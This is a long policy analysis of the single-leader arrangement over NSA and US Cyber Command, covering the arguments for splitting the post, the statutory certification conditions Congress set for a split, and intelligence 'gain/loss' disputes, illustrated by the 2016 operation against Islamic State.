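The best evidence against the argument is that Cyber Command has started to buy its own equipment while sharing a leader with NSA. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024) lists Cyber Command projects for "Cyber Weapons/Tools", sensors and operational infrastructure. The project names don't show how well the tools work or how many the command still borrows.

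Air Force Times' *Trump 2.0 and the fracture of US cyber power* goes further and argues that Cyber Command's early dependence on NSA has become mutual. It says the joint heads built shared processes, such as an integrated operations centre, that now make both organisations more effective. If so, Cyber Command no longer needs to separate from NSA to mature, and a split would make NSA less effective too. The argument that the command needs its own leader to grow was stronger in 2016 than it is now. The public record doesn't show whether separate leaders would have made it grow faster.

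### Telling a spy from an attacker

The last argument concerns what other governments believe. Chesney credits it to Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike.

Suppose engineers at a foreign power company find American software hidden in the network that controls their grid. The software may be there to copy documents or to cut the power on command. Spies and attackers break in by the same methods, so the engineers may be unable to tell which. In a crisis, their government might assume the software was meant for an attack and retaliate, even though nobody had planned one. If it could trace the software to an agency that only spies, it would have some reason to stay calm. Chesney compares this to American analysts who find a Russian break-in and want to know whether the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, or the GRU, its military intelligence service,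 was responsible.

The argument is serious because a mistake of this kind could start a war. But a split would help only if the foreign government found the software, correctly traced it to the United States, and worked out which American organisation put it there. It could identify the organisation only if NSA and Cyber Command used visibly different tools and servers. If their staff shared the same tools, having two leaders would not change the traces they left.

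Even a correct identification would offer limited comfort, because NSA may lawfully support a military operation, and access it obtained for spying this year could serve an attack next year. American officials may also prefer that their adversaries not learn to recognise NSA's work, since recognisable work is easier to find. Alperovitch's point, as Chesney reports it, is best understood as one about "greater institutional separation". It supports separate equipment and rules, and separate leaders would be a small part of that separation.

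### Project 2025

Project 2025, the conservative plan for Trump's second term, "explicitly calls for a split", according to The Record. The Heritage Foundation organised the project, but Di Pane's paper for the think tank four years earlier had recommended keeping one leader. Christopher Miller, who wrote the plan's chapter on defence, was acting secretary of defense in December 2020, when Trump's appointees at the Pentagon made a late and unsuccessful push for a split.

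*Chapter 4, Part 7* (Jackson, 2024), a reader's notes on that chapter, lists three aims for Cyber Command: to see that it is "properly focused", to make it more effective, and to "rationalize strategy and doctrine". Miller wanted to end the single-leader arrangement and have the command go on the offensive. He also wanted it to stop helping to protect elections, so that nobody would think the military was taking part in partisan politics. Supporters of a single leader often cite that election work as their best evidence.

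The chapter on intelligence in Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership* objects that the military can generally use many of its cyber capabilities only after an armed conflict has begun, and it urges the president to consider using all of the Pentagon's capabilities in covert action. It also raises concerns about abuse of power, particularly the use of intelligence for partisan purposes. Its remedies include audits, training and harsher penalties for leaks, but not separate leaders for NSA and Cyber Command.

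Clarke and colleagues wanted to separate the posts partly to make it harder for the government to use its powers without restraint, while Miller wanted to do so as part of a plan to use cyber power more freely. They could have supported the same bill, but they would soon have disagreed about whom to appoint and what the two organisations should do next.

### What officials have argued since 2013

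On 13 December 2013, the day the Review Group sent in its recommendations, White House officials announced that one military commander would continue to lead both organisations (Pace and Braun, 2013, *White House to keep NSA, cyber oversight together*). Caitlin Hayden, a spokeswoman for the National Security Council, called a single position "the most effective approach to accomplishing both agencies' missions" (UPI, 2013). Her statement answers the first argument, that two leaders would work better, but doesn't address the claim that one leader is dangerous even if he does the job well.

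When Obama came out for a split three years later, he didn't return to that claim. In his statement, he cited the maturity of the command and the need for dedicated leaders, and didn't mention surveillance, civilian control or the power of one officer. Techdirt's *Obama Pulls Cybercommand Control From NSA; Changes To Take Effect Whenever* (2016) nevertheless summed up his decision as "no one man should have all this power", a reason Obama had not given.

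One likely cause of the silence is that Congress had dealt with the main scandal directly. In 2015 it ended NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, so fewer people were angry enough to call for a reorganisation at Fort Meade. In 2019 Di Pane dismissed the push for a split after Snowden as largely political rather than militarily necessary. That is a poor objection to the civil liberties argument, which didn't depend on a split helping the military. But it is a fair sign of how the debate had changed, because by then both sides mostly argued about which arrangement would produce better operations.

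Obama adopted versions of the arguments about workload and the command's growth, so these have had the most influence on officials. The argument about signalling does not appear in his statement or in the Review Group's reasons for separating the posts, and it seems to have stayed mostly among specialists.

None of the four has persuaded the leaders of the relevant committees in Congress. Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee (not the admiral who once held both posts), told The Record in late 2024 that somebody would have to make the case to him, "because nobody's made it to me so far". Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called a split a bad idea but said he would listen to "a good, principled argument" for one.

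The concern about power hasn't entirely disappeared. A former official told The Record in 2024 that some people in the intelligence world were uncomfortable with a uniformed officer running the largest spy agency. The Review Group's members had raised the same objection under their own names in 2013, but the people the former official described were anonymous.

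## Congress's position: no split until conditions are certified

In December 2016, while officials in the Obama administration were pressing for a split, Congress set conditions for one. Section 1642 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2017, the yearly defence policy act, keeps one officer in charge of both organisations until the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certify that Cyber Command can do without the shared leadership. Congress has never voted that either arrangement is the right one.

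The same act ordered Cyber Command's promotion to a combatant command, so Congress removed it from Strategic Command while keeping it under the same leader as NSA. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the bill thwarted the officials who wanted separate heads. Senator John McCain of Arizona, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had pushed for the promotion, but *To Split or Not to Split* (Kohse and Mirasola, 2017) lists him among those who thought it foolish to separate organisations that had to work so closely. According to Chesney, other members of the armed services committees had the narrower worry that a hasty split would leave Cyber Command "not quite ready for prime time".

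The Senate Intelligence Committee had been leaning toward a split. emptywheel's *The SSCI Contemplates Splitting CyberCommand from DIRNSA* discusses a bill the committee approved earlier in 2016, which included language about separating the two posts. The rule Congress finally passed reflects the concerns of the committees that oversee the military.

### What the two officials must certify

The overall test is whether ending the arrangement would pose "unacceptable" risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness, which allows for some risk. The law gives no measure of risk, so the secretary and the chairman have to judge what is acceptable. They could reasonably accept a split that made operations take slightly longer to approve for six months, but presumably not one that left the command unable to disrupt an enemy's air defences in a war.

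Neither the secretary nor the chairman can certify alone. The armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees receive the certification (Chesney 2017, *Should NSA and CYBERCOM Split?*) but don't vote on it.

The two officials must also find that six specific conditions hold. In their original form, with an example of what might meet each one, they were:

1. Cyber Command and NSA each have "robust operational infrastructure" that is sufficient for their own missions. Infrastructure here includes the servers and relay machines through which operators reach a target without revealing who they are. Cyber Command might meet this condition if it could run a whole campaign through servers that NSA neither owned nor used.
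2. Robust systems and processes exist for planning, "deconflicting" and executing military cyber operations. Deconflicting means keeping agencies that work in the same network from spoiling each other's operations. A shared list of targets would help, along with duty officers at both organisations and a time limit after which an unsettled dispute goes to the secretary of defense.
3. The tools and weapons used in cyber operations are "sufficient for achieving required effects". If a war plan calls for shutting down a certain type of radar for an hour, the command needs tested software that can do it.
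4. Capabilities exist for intelligence collection and for "operational preparation of the environment", the military's term for the groundwork that precedes an operation, such as getting into a network and mapping it. Teams that could find a hidden way into a foreign military network, and keep it for months, would be an example.
5. Capabilities exist to train people, test tools and rehearse missions. A realistic copy of a target network would serve all three purposes, because a team could practise on it before touching the real one.
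6. The Cyber Mission Force has reached full operational capability. This meant that all 133 teams had to reach the required standard.

The conditions are loosely worded. The fourth doesn't specify whose capabilities must exist, so a firm agreement by NSA to supply access might be enough. There are no numerical thresholds for "robust" or "sufficient". In 2017 Chesney called the conditions "not onerous" and thought officials could easily deal with them once they had the political will to carry out a split. He saw only the sixth condition as a real obstacle, because the teams were still unfinished.

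The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-448, Part 8* records that Cyber Command had set itself a deadline of October 2018 for the whole force to reach full operational capability, and Kohse and Mirasola accordingly gave that month as the earliest for a split. They defined full operational capability as the point at which a command can independently carry out any mission in its remit. The force was ahead of schedule by early 2018, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-674, Part 8*, and the last teams qualified in May.

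Chesney was right that the text is loose, but he may have underestimated how hard it would be to get both the secretary and the chairman to sign. If they certify that the risk is acceptable and Cyber Command fails in a crisis soon afterwards, they will have to answer for it, and they face no comparable blame for withholding certification. By December 2020 they had still not issued one, and one officer still leads both organisations today.

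### How Congress tightened the rule

Congress first asked for information. In 2017 the House passed a bill requiring the secretary of defense to report on metrics and milestones for meeting the conditions, obstacles to meeting them, and any new money or legal authority a split would require. A Senate version focused on cost. The Senate Armed Services Committee had noticed that the administration's fiscal 2018 budget request included no money for separating the posts, which the committee expected to require several years of funding. The final act, for fiscal 2018, required a single report on the department's progress.

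The larger change came in December 2019, when section 1636 of the fiscal 2020 act rewrote two of the six conditions.

The third condition now covers "accesses" as well as tools and weapons, and requires Cyber Command to be "capable of acquiring or developing" all of them. Under the 2016 wording, the secretary and the chairman could have argued that tools borrowed from NSA were sufficient, since only the effect mattered. The command must now show that it can obtain its own, rather than rely on a promise of help from NSA. It may buy them, so it doesn't need to match NSA's engineers.

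The sixth condition now requires the Cyber Mission Force to have "demonstrated the capacity" to conduct national missions, such as deterring and disrupting an adversary's hackers; to defend the Defense Department's own networks; and to support other combatant commands, including by targeting an enemy's military assets. Cyber Command might cite its 2018 operation against Russian election interference as evidence that it can conduct national missions. A regional commander's successful use of a cyberattack against enemy equipment would be evidence that it can support other commands.

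Later evidence suggests that the original sixth condition was too weak, although the timing of this amendment looks unfair to supporters of a split. The teams had met that condition in May 2018, and Congress made it harder nineteen months later. In December 2022 Congress ordered the Defense Department to plan how to correct "readiness shortfalls" in the same teams, according to a law printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Combatant Commands* (2024). Congress emphasised three jobs: developing access, developing tools and analysing how to exploit a target. These are largely the skills that Cyber Command needs to meet the revised third condition. A related section of the law referred to "chronic shortages of proficient personnel" in key roles, more than four years after the force had officially reached full capability.

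Even Congress's plans for making the command more self-sufficient relied on NSA. In 2022 Congress ordered a new office to develop the command's operational systems, and listed NSA's Capabilities Directorate among the places the office should draw expert staff from. It gave the department until December 2027 to move responsibility for the programmes that develop these systems from the military services to the command. The law describes them as joint systems that support the full range of military cyber operations, and the office must also connect them with tools and intelligence systems acquired through other programmes. A secretary who wanted to certify that the conditions for a split were met before that transfer was complete would have to explain why the command could already manage without a shared leader.

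The 2019 act also required the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence to brief Congress twice a year on the relationship between NSA and Cyber Command. In December 2020, when a late push for a split caught Congress by surprise, Chesney thought these briefings should be far more frequent and should include documents on progress towards each condition. A bill then before Congress left the conditions for a split unchanged but called for a study of how the department plans and deconflicts cyber operations. The study would include Cyber Command's "intelligence gain-loss decisions", which are judgments about whether an attack is worth the loss of intelligence access it would cause.

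### Section 1508 and the claim that it "preserves" the arrangement

In December 2025 Trump signed the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 and, on the same day, nominated Rudd to lead both organisations. Section 1508 of the act bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" of Cyber Command's commander. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* said this language "effectively preserves" joint leadership and adds a layer of protection for it. Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary of the bill, also treated the spending bar as preserving it. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) said only that the bill "appears to preserve" it.

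The quoted clause does not mention NSA or the director's post. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1508 as a ban on using funds to modify the commander's authorities and does not connect it with the joint post.

This matters because the two posts carry separate powers. If a president appointed someone else to run NSA and left the Cyber Command commander's duties unchanged, the commander would lose the NSA job but arguably none of the authorities that come with leading Cyber Command. On that reading, section 1508 would not stop a split.

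The opposite reading is also reasonable. A commander who no longer ran NSA could no longer order its staff to support his operations, and a lawyer could call that a reduction in his responsibilities. The phrase "organizational oversight" might also cover his supervision of NSA, although it could equally refer to other officials' supervision of him. The press accounts therefore plausibly describe the section's political purpose, but they overstate how certain its legal effect is.

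Section 1508 protects more clearly against a different change, in which the Pentagon keeps one officer in charge of both organisations but moves some of Cyber Command's powers elsewhere. Congress was evidently willing to have the department study such changes, since section 1505 of the same act requires exercises that compare different models for commanding cyberspace operations. But section 1508 restricts the department's ability to carry out any change that would weaken the commander.

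None of these four accounts mentions an exception to section 1508. The Congressional Research Service explains that section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain teams that test the military's cyber defences unless he gives Congress a specified certification, but it describes no similar exception in section 1508. This contrast suggests that section 1508 has none.

Section 1508 probably applies only for a short time. Rounds introduced a similar bill in July 2025. According to Congress.wiki (2025), which summarises legislation, that bill covered only fiscal 2026 funds and protected the commander's authorities as they stood on 1 June 2025. If section 1508 has the same limit, it stopped applying to new money when the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026.

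Congress could renew it in the next annual act. The House version, H.R. 8800, introduced on 13 May 2026, went to the full House with an amendment on 15 June (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Without a renewal, section 1642 would remain the main legal obstacle to a split. It names the arrangement directly and does not depend on a single year's funding.

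### Which mistakes the rule guards against

Under section 1642, one officer continues to lead both organisations if nobody acts. Congress set a demanding test for ending the arrangement but none for continuing it, so anyone who wants two leaders has to show that Cyber Command is ready.

The secretary and the chairman can each block a split by declining to sign. This is an unusual power for the chairman, who is a military adviser. Under federal law, he doesn't gain command authority even when the secretary assigns him to oversee the combatant commands. Congress usually gives the president more freedom to reorganise those commands. In peacetime, the president must notify and brief Congress within 60 days after significantly changing a command's missions or responsibilities. But Congress requires the secretary and the chairman to agree before the joint post is split.

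The director of national intelligence has to help brief Congress but doesn't sign the certification and can't approve or block a split, even though a split would change the leadership of the country's largest spy agency. The officer who holds both posts doesn't sign either, but he has influence because the secretary and the chairman would need much of their evidence from his staff.

The rule sets no deadline, so the two officials can leave the question open as long as the required briefings continue. As Kohse and Mirasola describe it, certification would let the president begin a split but would not require one.

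Nearly everything the officials must certify concerns military readiness. The overall test covers the risk to Cyber Command's effectiveness but not to NSA's. The first condition does protect NSA's infrastructure, and the fourth mentions intelligence collection, though mainly as support for operations. Taken literally, the rule would allow a split that seriously harmed NSA's other intelligence work, as long as Cyber Command could still fight and both organisations had the infrastructure they needed.

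None of the six conditions concerns privacy, oversight by Congress or the courts, or the amount of power held by one officer. The second condition comes closest, because a fixed process for settling disputes could limit what one person decides alone. But it requires only a process that works for military operations, which two officers at Fort Meade could run well without consulting anyone outside.

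Suppose Congress learned that a joint head had misused NSA's surveillance powers to help a military operation. This would not make any of the six conditions easier to meet. If Cyber Command still lacked enough tools of its own, section 1642 would keep the posts together, whoever held them, until Congress changed the law. The president could dismiss the officer, but his successor would inherit the same combination of powers. For a reader persuaded by the Review Group's argument about checks and balances, this is the rule's main defect. (A similar rule for an AGI project could include conditions on power and oversight as well as readiness.)

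The rule makes sense as a guard against splitting the leadership too early. If Cyber Command lost NSA's help during a conflict, it could not quickly replace the tools and hidden access it had been using, whereas a joint leadership that lasts a few years too long can still end later. Chesney thought it nearly impossible for outsiders to form a strong view on how to balance the arguments, and saw this as the reason for having conditions. Congress gave the decision to people who could see the classified evidence and made them responsible for it.

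This defence is strongest if waiting does little harm. If critics are right that Cyber Command neglects its own tools because it can borrow NSA's, waiting prolongs the weakness that the 2019 amendment requires the command to overcome. If they are right about concentrated power, each extra year carries some risk of abuse. The rule doesn't account for either harm. A better rule would keep the readiness test but also require the secretary and the chairman to explain, every few years, why one leader was still the better choice.

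### Obama's objection, and a split without certification

Obama signed section 1642 into law but objected to it in his signing statement. He wrote that the president and his officials should decide how to organise the military's commands, and called the burdens Congress had attached to a split "unnecessary and bureaucratic". He argued that cyber threats moved too fast for such burdens, and that the government needed agility in organising its capabilities.

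His point about agility has some force, since five of the original conditions could keep officials arguing for years over words such as "robust". His point about executive control is weaker, because the Constitution gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress had already made the heads of both organisations subject to Senate confirmation. Chesney noted that Obama did not claim the section was unconstitutional. The Trump administration later treated it as binding too, at least in public. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Pomerleau (2018) said officials were still considering when to end the arrangement, "consistent with the requirements in section 1642".

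A later president might be less careful. The simplest way to separate the two roles would be to dismiss the joint head and leave each organisation's deputy in charge of it, which is what Gates's 2009 order prescribed for a vacancy. None of the six conditions covers a vacancy, so the president's lawyers could call the separation temporary, though that would become harder to believe the longer it lasted.

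A permanent split would require two nominations, which gives the Senate its strongest means of enforcing the rule. It could refuse to confirm a separate director of NSA until it received the certification. But if a majority of senators liked both nominees and confirmed them, they would in practice excuse the breach. The House also voted for the rule but has no say in appointments, so it would have to respond by withholding money, for example for the separate offices and systems that two independent organisations would need.

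The courts would probably help less, so most of the enforcement would be political. Judges usually turn away individual members of Congress who sue because a president has ignored a law, and few other people could show that the split had personally injured them. A judge might also hesitate to tell the president who should command a military organisation.

A president could follow the letter of the law and avoid most of these problems by replacing a reluctant secretary or chairman with someone willing to sign. Section 1642 requires no outside audit of the findings, and its language is general enough that a weak certification might be hard to disprove. Requiring two signatures rather than one makes this harder, because the president may have to replace two people and get both successors confirmed by the Senate. But if the president replaces the chairman, the chairman's independence depends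 on who gets the job.

The damage from an unlawful split would depend partly on how long it lasted. In December 2020 Chesney expected that the incoming Biden administration could probably suspend a last-minute split before much had changed. Reversing one after two years would be harder, because by then the organisations might have separate budgets and staff rules, and might have stopped giving each other routine access to their systems.

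### The opposite rule for the director of national intelligence

Congress took a different approach to joint leadership in 2004. Until then, one official, the director of central intelligence, ran the CIA and was also supposed to coordinate the other intelligence agencies. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluded that this official had too many jobs. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence separate from the head of the CIA.

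The act forbids the director to serve at the same time as head of the CIA or any other intelligence agency. The ban, now in section 3023 of Title 50, applies however capable the director is and whether or not the agencies have shown that they can manage under separate leaders. No official can waive it by certifying that a combined post would work better. A president who wanted the director to run NSA as well would need Congress to change the law.

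In both cases Congress had to decide whether the person who settles disputes between agencies should also run one of them. It decided against this for the intelligence agencies, where a coordinator who also ran the CIA might favour it when dividing money and work, or be too busy running it to coordinate the others. At Fort Meade, Congress left one person to run both NSA and Cyber Command and settle disputes between them, and made the arrangement hard to end.

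The two rules are easier to reconcile than they look. A director of national intelligence who ran the CIA would have had a stake in one agency among many. The officer who leads both NSA and Cyber Command has a stake in both sides of a dispute between them, so he has less reason to favour one. This difference addresses the worry about favouritism better than the worry about workload, which applied to the old director of central intelligence and applies equally to an officer running two large organisations.

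It also doesn't address the concern about power, because an official who treats two organisations fairly still controls both. The 2004 ban limits such control only within the intelligence community. Cyber Command is a military command, so the ban doesn't prevent an intelligence chief from leading it. The ban also doesn't prevent the director of national intelligence from leading a body other than an intelligence agency, such as a White House task force.

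## Who decides when spying and attacking conflict

The officer who leads both NSA and Cyber Command settles disputes between them. Supporters think this makes him a fair judge, because a bad ruling either way hurts an organisation he leads. Critics think he has a conflict of interest and may care more about one organisation than the other. Nearly all the disputes are secret, but the government has released documents on one large operation, against Islamic State in 2016, that allow a partial test of these views.

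### A server with two uses

Suppose Islamic State rents a server from a hosting company in a country friendly to the United States. NSA got into the server months ago and has been reading its administrators' messages. The server also hosts the group's recruiting videos, and Cyber Command wants to wipe it before allied troops attack a city the group holds. Officials call the choice between wiping the server and continuing to read the messages an "intelligence gain/loss" decision.

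If NSA gets one useful lead a week from the server and expects to keep its access for another six months, wiping the server would deprive it of about 26 leads. As The Cipher Brief points out, the enemy learns from a noisy attack that the Americans can get into his network, so he can change his codes, tighten his security and warn the rest of the group. NSA might then also lose other machines that it entered in the same way.

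The gain depends on how long the attack works. If the group has copies of the videos and puts them back online in three days, the attack has kept them offline only for that time. That could matter a great deal during an assault on a city but very little in a quiet month. An attack can also produce intelligence. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) recounts how American forces disrupted communications from an Islamic State headquarters in Iraq. Its leaders moved to their backup command posts, which revealed the locations, and air strikes followed.

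Cyber Command usually has options between wiping a server and leaving it alone. It could copy everything before wiping it, delete the videos but keep the message accounts, or wait until the morning of the assault.

Other agencies then give their views. In 2016 every offensive mission needed a "strike package", according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony*. The package consisted of a gain/loss assessment, an assessment of the political and military consequences, a legal review and a plan of the operation. The command also had to check with other agencies whether attacking its targets would interfere with their work. In this example, the CIA might have an informant among the server's users, the FBI might be gathering evidence for a prosecution, and the State Department might not want to upset the country where the server sits. An agency that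 opposed the plan could lodge a formal objection, called a "non-concur".

If the conflict is only between NSA and Cyber Command, the joint head decides. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported that Nakasone made these decisions when he held both posts. If another agency objects, the joint head cannot overrule it. Under the 2016 rules, he had to persuade the agency or take the matter to the secretary of defense. From there it could go to two White House committees, one of deputy department heads and one of department heads.

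### The same decision under one head and two

When one officer leads both organizations, NSA's analysts tell him what they would lose from an attack, Cyber Command's planners tell him what they would gain, and he decides, perhaps within the hour. If he orders the attack, the analysts can't easily appeal, because complaining to the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence would mean going over their own boss's head.

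If NSA and Cyber Command had separate heads, the director of NSA could refuse to give up the server. The commander of Cyber Command would then have to persuade him or appeal to the secretary of defense, who is in charge of both. The director of national intelligence might side with NSA, and that disagreement could go to the White House. The assault on the city may start before the dispute is settled, but someone who runs neither organisation would hear both sides.

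An appeal helps only if Cyber Command knows what to ask for, and a separate NSA might not mention that it had access to the server. Michael Sulmeyer warned in War on the Rocks in 2017 that after a split NSA could isolate itself and do less for the command, whereas a shared boss can break a "log-jam". He still thought the question was when and how to split, not whether to. Five years later he sat on Dunford's four-member review group, which agreed that the benefits of one leader outweighed the drawbacks. Either he had changed his mind or he thought it was still too early to split.

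A single leader can also hide disputes, because if he settles them quickly inside Fort Meade, the secretary of defense may never hear of them. That does little harm if he is even-handed, but if he favors one side, his superiors will have trouble noticing.

A joint head might favor one mission even though he answers for both, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally visible. Nobody can point to the plot that NSA would have overheard if an attack hadn't ended its access, but a general whose attack has been refused knows exactly what he didn't get, and complains. This would push a joint head towards attacking. But an officer who has spent his career in signals intelligence knows how long it takes to get into a network, and may be slow to give up that access.

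Some former officials thought the double role worsened the tension between spies and soldiers. Sternstein (2013), in *Hagel Could Remove One of the NSA Chief's Key Duties*, illustrated the choice between spying and attacking with a general who is about to kill an al-Qaeda leader with a drone when he overhears the man discussing a plot to bomb an American subway line. If the general strikes, he may never learn which city is in danger.

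Separate agencies can settle such conflicts without a common boss. OODA Loop's *Time to Separate CYBERCOM or Get Off the Pot* notes that NSA and the CIA keep their technical operations from interfering with each other, though they have different heads. But two agencies that both want to stay hidden have an easier problem than one that wants to spy and one that wants to attack.

### The campaign against Islamic State

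On 5 May 2016 Cyber Command ordered the creation of Joint Task Force Ares, a unit to develop and use malware to damage Islamic State's networks, computers and phones. Nakasone, then head of Army Cyber Command, led it under Rogers. The task force could pursue the group's networks anywhere in the world, according to Martelle, who studied the declassified orders at the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that collects government records. It had to coordinate with Central Command, Special Operations Command and an intelligence body whose name the censors removed.

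The campaign began badly. In July 2016 the Washington Post reported that defence leaders were frustrated with its pace, and that Cyber Command lacked the right staff and a full set of tools for this enemy. Planners finished a concept for a larger operation, Glowing Symphony, on 12 September, and Strategic Command authorised it on 8 November.

The operators obtained passwords for administrator accounts at the hosting sites that Islamic State used, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, which summarises a later Washington Post report. They deleted files, including battlefield videos, and changed the passwords to lock the propagandists out. During the operation the teams updated Cyber Command every six hours, or sooner if they disagreed among themselves or another part of the military asked them to stop.

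The hosting sites were in about 35 countries, many of them allies, and officials argued over whether to tell those governments first. CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Clapper, the director of national intelligence, thought secrecy would damage relations with countries whose help they needed against terrorism. Carter, who had become secretary of defense, Rogers and Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that a warning could leak and ruin the operation. The United States notified 15 countries and acted in about a third of them.

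In *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020), former officials also describe a worry that taking down Islamic State propaganda would interfere with allies who were quietly using it to learn about the group. One of them said the disagreement was over the operation's scope, not whether to have one, and was in some cases "a classic debate of collect vs destroy".

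According to Cyber Command's own assessment, formal objections remained at the end of the consultation. Rogers and the head of Strategic Command learned the results, and Cyber Command arranged meetings between senior leaders to resolve the objections. Some remained, so Rogers took them to Carter, as the rules required. The two White House committees met several times and changed the plan, and the revised operation went ahead.

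The best-documented dispute of this kind went to the White House even though NSA and Cyber Command had the same leader. He could rule on NSA's access but not on the CIA's, the FBI's or an ally's. Chesney similarly wrote in 2017 that a joint head mainly settles the conflict between collecting and attacking, and does little to protect the other interests that an attack abroad can harm. The contrast supporters draw between one quick decision and a slow appeal therefore holds only in some cases. In the server example, a shared boss would save time if NSA were the only agency that objected.

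It isn't clear how much the appeal harmed the operation. In the main text of its assessment, Cyber Command wrote that the objections were resolved in a way that preserved the operation's "timing and tempo". In an appendix, it wrote that the time spent on the objections had prevented it from doing something as originally designed, but the censors removed the description of what that was. Volz could not determine how long the delay lasted or how much it mattered.

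Frustration with the process helped persuade the Trump administration to loosen the rules in 2018, and offensive operations now need less consultation between agencies. The 2016 appeal route is therefore a poor guide to how often other agencies can stop an attack today. With fewer agencies involved, more probably depends on the joint head's judgment.

### Did Rogers favour collection?

The Washington Post quoted a senior military official as saying that by September 2016 Carter and his top aides had come to believe, "whether or not it's true", that NSA was "winning out" over the war effort. The New York Times reported that the same frustration contributed to an attempt later that year to have Obama remove Rogers.

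After leaving office, Carter wrote in *A Lasting Defeat* that when Cyber Command produced something useful, the intelligence agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent its use" on the grounds that it would hinder collection. He said he would have understood this if the agencies had been supplying a steady stream of intelligence he could act on, but they weren't.

This is the strongest public evidence for the complaint, because Carter was in charge of both organisations. But he blamed the intelligence community in general and didn't accuse Rogers of siding with NSA. He was just as critical of Cyber Command, which he said "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques". If the command had few weapons that worked, having someone else settle its conflicts with NSA would not have led to many more attacks. Rogers also sided with Carter against the heads of the CIA and the FBI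 in the argument over notifying allies. He evidently didn't support the intelligence agencies on everything, though this doesn't clear him of favouring NSA, because that argument wasn't about whether to give up NSA's access to a server.

If he did lean towards collection, he "may well have been quite right to do so", Chesney thought, because the attacks achieved less than their advocates expected. Sanger and Schmitt (2017), in *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment*, reported that officials first judged Glowing Symphony a success because the battlefield videos disappeared, but later found that Islamic State had restored the material or moved it to other servers.

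The released documents are more favourable but don't contradict this. After thirty days Cyber Command rated its execution as successful, with only two indicators below the top grade. Those indicators measured whether the teams had done what they planned. The command wrote that it had "imposed time and resource costs" on Islamic State's media operation, that some of the disruption was temporary, and that the full impact was difficult to assess.

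Outside evidence suggests that Glowing Symphony may have reduced the group's online activity. Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, tracked English-language extremist accounts on Twitter from February 2016 to April 2017. Martelle notes that their activity rose and fell repeatedly until November 2016, when Glowing Symphony was authorised, and then dropped sharply without recovering. But Iraqi forces had begun their assault on Mosul, the group's largest city, in October. Evan Kohlmann of Flashpoint, a security company, told the Washington Post that so many of the group's video makers and media chiefs had been killed that its output would have fallen without any hacking. Nobody has published data that would separate the effects of the hacking from those of the military campaign.

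The operation also produced less intelligence than its planners had hoped. They meant to copy data from the servers and use it against the group, but the command couldn't handle the terabytes it collected, according to a news article in the National Security Archive's collection. In the gain/loss calculation, copying a server before wiping it reduces the loss only if somebody can read the copy.

Carter's criticism and the results support opposite conclusions about whether attacking Islamic State's networks was worth the lost intelligence. Rogers had little to protect if NSA was learning little from the networks, but he also had little to gain by attacking if the videos came back within days or weeks. Without the individual gain/loss assessments, an outsider can't say whether the loss or the gain was smaller.

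### The opposite complaint

Four years later, critics worried that intelligence was losing out. In December 2020 the government discovered that hackers, presumably Russian, had got into dozens of federal networks through software from SolarWinds. NSA had not anticipated the breach. In *Time to End the Dual Hat?*, Borghard reported that some people argued the agency's support for Cyber Command's operations had contributed to the failure, and she asked the incoming Biden administration to investigate. She noted that under a newer policy of confronting hackers outside American networks, the command needed more tactical intelligence from NSA than before.

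Borghard reported this as an argument, not a finding, and there is no public evidence that it was correct. The complaint after SolarWinds was that NSA's people were busy helping Cyber Command when they could have been looking for Russian spies, whereas the complaint against Rogers was that he refused attacks to protect NSA's access. A former official told The Record in 2024 that some insiders believe Cyber Command drains NSA's resources, but that isn't a complaint about lost access either.

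Rudd, the current head, has made support for military operations a priority. He ordered NSA's reorganisation in September 2026 to get intelligence to battlefields faster, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). One of the new centres deals with combat support, but another deals with global intelligence, and it is not clear how the change will affect relations with Cyber Command. Getting intelligence to troops faster doesn't require Rudd to give up any sources.

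Both complaints could be true, since Rogers may have leaned towards collection and Nakasone towards operations. Nakasone had commanded Ares in 2016, when other agencies were holding up its plans, and two years later he became the person who decided such disputes. The delays could naturally have made him more willing to approve attacks, though no published ruling shows that they did. His long career in intelligence apparently didn't prevent the later complaint, so an officer's background doesn't reliably predict how critics will see him.

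Cyber Command had a different head in 2020 than in 2016, but it also had more complete teams, looser rules and a mission that kept it in daily contact with foreign hackers. Any head of both organisations might have approved more operations under those conditions. Both complaints could also apply to the same officer at the same time, if he refused to expose NSA's best sources but lent many of NSA's analysts to the command.

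So far as the balance does depend on the officer, a joint head is the fairer judge only if the right person is appointed. A split would not remove this problem, because the hardest disputes would go to the secretary of defense, who also has preferences and is responsible for winning wars. Carter, the secretary in 2016, wanted more attacks on Islamic State than he was getting. If he had heard every appeal, he would probably have approved attacks that Rogers refused, and the results of Glowing Symphony give little reason to think those decisions would have been better. The advantage of two heads is that the NSA director could argue for keeping a source without also being responsible for the attack.

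### Britain's National Cyber Force

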